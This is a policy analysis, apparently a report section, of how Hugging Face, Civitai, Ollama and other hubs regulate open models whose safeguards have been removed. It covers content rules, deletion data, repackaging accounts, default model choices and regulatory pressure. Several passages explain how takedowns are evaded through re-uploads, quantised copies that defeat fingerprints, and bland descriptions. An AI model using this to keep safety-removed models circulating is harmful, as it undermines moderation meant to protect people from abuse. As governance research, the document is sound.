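New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is aimed at the same group of companies. It requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Few fine-tuners have that much revenue. A large bank might, but adapting an existing model for its own staff wouldn't normally make it a frontier developer.

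Both laws could indirectly affect people who modify models. A vendor that has to publish its approach to serious risks may test modified versions of a model more carefully before releasing the weights. Someone who later publishes a copy that has had its refusals removed has no frontier-developer duties under either law. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses that copy for fraud or hacking.

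## Rules and enforcement at model hubs and local-app registries

A hub can take down or hide a public derivative of a model without going to court, so it has more practical control over derivatives than a vendor has through its licence. Hugging Face uses that control against some sexual and criminal content but leaves up thousands of models whose safeguards have been removed. When a model disappears, compressed copies often remain in other accounts. Which model a hub or desktop app offers first probably affects most users more than which models it bans.

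### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 2026. The policy bans all sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the subject's consent (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). It also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). Before uploading a model, users "must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

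None of these rules mentions safety-removed models. Hugging Face could extend its malware rule to any model that would write malicious code on request, but that would cover some vendors' chat checkpoints as well as many safety-removed models, and would ban much of the hub. The company seems to judge models by their intended purpose. In October 2026 it removed a model marketed for hacking, but it still hosts thousands that their makers describe only as "uncensored".

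Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning changes. ConductAtlas criticises this clause for giving no criteria, process or notice requirements. Hugging Face could therefore start taking down models that have had their safeguards removed without rewriting its policy, but uploaders would have little idea what was allowed.

GitHub is more explicit about how it decides. It bans projects that promote using AI tools for child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and it judges each project in context, including how its developers configure and market it. A hub could use the same test to distinguish a model marketed for writing ransomware from one marketed for writing horror stories. An uploader could evade the test with a bland description, but then fewer people searching for such a model would find it.

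### Access forms, labels and search ranking

An access form makes people identify themselves before they can download a model. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to use one, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Automatic approval mostly creates a record of who accepted the terms. Manual approval can keep strangers from downloading a sensitive research model, but only until an approved user publishes a copy, because the form does not carry over to derivatives.

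Hugging Face also has a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag. According to ConductAtlas, contributors add the tag themselves, and it places a click-through warning in front of the model. Users can turn these warnings off in their settings. The tag helps people avoid erotica, but it doesn't indicate whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so a maths fine-tune that had accidentally lost most of its refusals would carry no warning.

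A more useful label would report a test result. Chen and colleagues recommend that hubs show each model's history, licence, parent and risk scores together. Testing the 1,000 most-downloaded chat models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts would require a million short answers, a modest job for a company that hosts over three million models. The results would alert builders who had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, as well as people choosing between copies of that model. The label would also help people find the models that refuse least, but they can already look for "uncensored" in model names.

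Hugging Face can also lower a model in its listings or remove it from them. ConductAtlas quotes "Unranking the Content" from the policy's list of enforcement actions. Fewer people then come across the model by chance, but researchers who have the link can still get the files. The company does not appear to do this routinely to models with their safeguards removed, since one was on its trending list in October 2026.

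### Parent, licence and version fields

Uploaders can leave the parent and licence fields blank, and many do. If Hugging Face required a parent, it could find more of a model's derivatives when it removed the original, and downloaders could check what they were getting. But uploaders forced to name a parent might pick any answer. Declared parents are almost always correct today, perhaps because only people who care about the field use it.

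The hub could check some of these answers itself, because it holds the files. A lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, so a program could compare a new upload with well-known checkpoints and suggest the most likely parent. Heavy retraining and merging would make the parent harder to identify.

A less familiar field on Hugging Face lets uploaders point to a newer version of a model. Chen and colleagues found that only 1,899 of 1.82 million models had it filled in, although about 145,000 had received a substantive update after release. People who download an old chat checkpoint currently have to find out elsewhere whether a version with better safety tuning exists. If vendors filled in the field, Hugging Face could warn them.

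### Enforcement relies heavily on reports

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. The report opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation* page. The uploader can respond and others can see how the company handles complaints, but people can also learn which models to copy before they are removed. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

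Even the clearest rules are not fully enforced. In July 2025, Transformer reported models that made sexual images of celebrities, and Hugging Face removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) tested image editors that run on Hugging Face's own site. Seven of the nine most popular would undress a woman in a photo when given a plain request. Only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation, The Next Web reports.

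The audit relied partly on an AI model as judge and left out private and gated tools. It also covered applications that Hugging Face ran on its own site, which the company can control far more closely than a downloaded file. A week after the report came out, AI Forensics, the non-profit that produced it, used a prototype to find such tools automatically. Hugging Face could test popular language models in a similar way by sending them prompts, though it would first have to decide which results break its rules.

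The rules on bulk activity also seem largely unenforced. The company counts "excessive bulk activity" as spam (ConductAtlas reproduces the clause), but most of the scripted Qwen uploads from 2024 were still online a year later.

Outside pressure has changed the rules at least once. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the hub to create child sexual exploitation material. The company then changed its rules to require users to reduce risks before uploading. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The European Commission was examining the AI Forensics findings in 2026, according to MLex. None of this pressure concerned text models that merely refuse fewer requests.

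### What deleting a model does to its copies

Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of Hugging Face between March and July 2025. On average, 6,190 models disappeared each week and 27,311 new ones arrived. The snapshots don't show whether the uploader or Hugging Face deleted a model, so they can be used to measure the effects of deletion but not how strictly the company enforces its rules.

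About 127 parent models were deleted each week, and together they had 299 direct derivatives. Most of the 528 models that lost a link in their recorded lineage each week still worked. A full fine-tune, a merge or a quantised copy contains all the weights it needs, so deleting its parent removes only information about its origin.

Adapters are the exception, because they can't run without the parent model. Deleting a safety-removed parent can stop new users from running some adapters, though its compressed copies still work. Anyone who already has the parent on disk, or finds an exact copy under another account, can still run the adapters.

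Popular parent models are rarely deleted. The deleted ones had about 2.4 direct derivatives each, compared with roughly 11 for the average parent on the hub. These figures therefore come mostly from obscure models, and deleting a widely copied one would affect many more derivatives.

Quantised copies, which run most easily on a home computer, also seem to last longer than other derivatives. About 29 fine-tunes and adapters disappeared for every 100 added, compared with about 8 for every 100 quantised copies. Hobbyists probably delete failed experiments, while accounts that repackage models have little reason to delete their copies.

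To remove a model completely, a hub would also have to find its copies. A fingerprint of each file would identify exact re-uploads, and hubs could share lists of fingerprints. But quantising a model changes every weight file, so the fingerprints no longer match. The hub would then have to rely on the uploader's statement of which model the copy came from, or compare the weights.

### The repackaging account that vanished

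10a Labs reports that the second-largest repackager of safety-removed models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, after the study's data was collected. The account's owner had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of those in the study, and chose most of the models by looking for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs doesn't identify who removed the profile and models. It may have been Hugging Face or the owner, so the removal can't be counted as an example of enforcement.

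10a Labs writes that the account's 936 models persist as downstream copies, but does not say how many survive or how easy they are to find. Some very likely persist, because the account was compressing other people's models. The originals did not depend on the account, and anyone who has one can quickly make a new compressed copy.

Even if all 936 copies had disappeared for good, the average number of compressed copies per original would have fallen only from 2.4 to 2.1. Losing the three largest repackagers would have reduced it to 1.1. 10a Labs therefore calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply chain, and argues that action there would affect more of the supply than action against the many people who make the originals.

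The work is neither secret nor expensive, so others might quickly take over, which would undermine that argument. There is also commercial demand. One company that sells access to uncensored models commissioned its own from a well-known producer, and community accounts published 73 repackaged versions of it. Removing the main repackagers would probably cause inconvenience for weeks or months, but no study has measured how long a gap would last.

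### Civitai's 2025 ban

The image-model site Civitai is a clearer example of strong enforcement. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on models made to depict real people. 404 Media had reported that people were using the site to create pornography of others without their consent. The ban covered a whole category, so moderators did not have to wait for complaints about individual models.

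Civitai gave uploaders brief notice before removing their models. Users had already begun organising an archive, and the announcement sped up their work. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, which also forbade sexual content made without consent. Advance notice is fair to uploaders who have done nothing wrong, but here it also gave other people time to save the models.

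The 5,000 models show that a ban at one hub can shift supply to another. Nobody has reported how many people used these models before and after the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban reduced their use. An archive that users must already know about may well reach fewer of them than a popular site with a gallery and a search box.

Image models are a fair comparison in one respect, since users can copy and re-upload both image and language models. But most of the image models were probably small adapters, which are easier to save in bulk than language models of 15 gigabytes each. The rule was also easier to apply, because a model of a named person usually has an obvious purpose and an identifiable victim. A language model with its safety training removed can write a novel or a phishing email, and no one can tell from its files which its users want.

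Payment companies would also have less influence over the many language-model uploaders who charge nothing. They could still pressure a hub that sells subscriptions or a service that sells access to uncensored models.

### How Ollama, LM Studio and ModelScope differ

Many people never visit Hugging Face's site, because a desktop program fetches the model for them. If Hugging Face removes a model, the effect on these users depends on where their program gets its files.

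| Service | Where it gets model files | If Hugging Face removes a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Its own registry, or Hugging Face by direct link | Registry copies remain; direct links stop working |
| LM Studio | Mostly Hugging Face, through a search box in the app | New downloads of that copy stop |
| ModelScope | Its own servers | Copies remain |

Ollama is a program for running models locally, with a registry that works like a small hub. Ollama selects the models in its main library, and users can publish others under their own accounts. The library includes a well-known family of models with their safeguards taken out. Ollama could remove that family from the library and still let people install it from a user's account.

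LM Studio, a desktop app, recommends some models and lets users search Hugging Face for others. It therefore inherits many of Hugging Face's decisions but controls its own recommendations. Alibaba's ModelScope is a full hub and has to follow Chinese law, which puts more weight on political content than Western hubs' rules do. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope, and there seems to be no public count of the models with safeguards removed that it hosts or takes down.

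### Defaults may reach more people than bans

Ollama's defaults can keep users from accidentally bypassing a model's chat tuning. In Ollama, the plain name "qwen2.5" installs the 7B checkpoint with Alibaba's chat tuning, compressed to 4 bits. On Hugging Face, the plain name Qwen2.5-7B refers to the base checkpoint, which lacks that tuning.

Suppose 100,000 people install a model through an app, and 80,000 of them take the first one it offers. If the developer changes that default from a weakly tuned merge to a vendor's chat checkpoint, all 80,000 get the vendor's tuning. A ban on models with their safety training removed would affect at most the other 20,000, and anyone determined to find such a model could look elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but changing the default would affect many more people than the ban whenever most people accept the default.

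The evidence on how developers choose models only partly supports this. Many of the applications that 10a Labs found use the safety-removed family in Ollama's library. But the 109 applications built on models from another producer have 4,264 GitHub stars, more than a third of the total for all applications. The developers of some of the best-known applications evidently did not choose the easiest option.

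Application developers set defaults as well. 10a Labs found 110 applications that connect to the messaging service Telegram, some of which use an uncensored model to run a chatbot. People who talk to such a bot may never learn which model it runs, and they won't see a warning on the model's download page.

### Neutral hosting or intervention

Hugging Face argues that openness spreads power over AI more widely and lets more people look for harms, but its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness also means less control over risk. Public hosting also helps researchers. 10a Labs, Lin and colleagues, and Sokhansanj could count and test models with their safeguards removed only because people had published them openly. If hubs drove these models into private channels, outsiders would know less about them, and most of the people who lost easy access would be those using them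 for legal purposes such as writing fiction.

Hubs can enforce their content rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the rules against impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to Biden. Because Hugging Face hosts most of the world's open models, such inconsistency can seriously harm political speech, even if the company only means to avoid trouble.

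People who want hubs to intervene argue that hubs already do more than store models. eSafety compares them to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers" of powerful models. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked Hugging Face what review it had carried out before letting the public use the image editors in the AI Forensics audit. The senator also cited a lead researcher's view that the company is responsible for predictable results even if it lacks the means or will to moderate.

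The gatekeeper argument is strongest when Hugging Face runs or promotes the model. A trending list doesn't have to be neutral, and people who want a model with its safeguards removed for research or fiction can still get it if the list leaves it out. Taking a model down is easier to justify when its makers advertise it for crime or sexual abuse. Banning every model that refuses less would remove many lawful ones, and copies in other accounts and registries would limit the ban's effect on serious misuse.

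### NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September, NVIDIA's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*; Angelo, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*). The deal had not closed by 4 December, and NVIDIA was still aiming to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

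The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA hardware. The announcement made no commitment about content rules or search ranking. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models on the hub, so as the hub's owner it would rank its own models alongside its competitors'. It would also have the computing power to test popular uploads for weakened refusals, and Huang said NVIDIA could improve safety and model evaluation, among other things.
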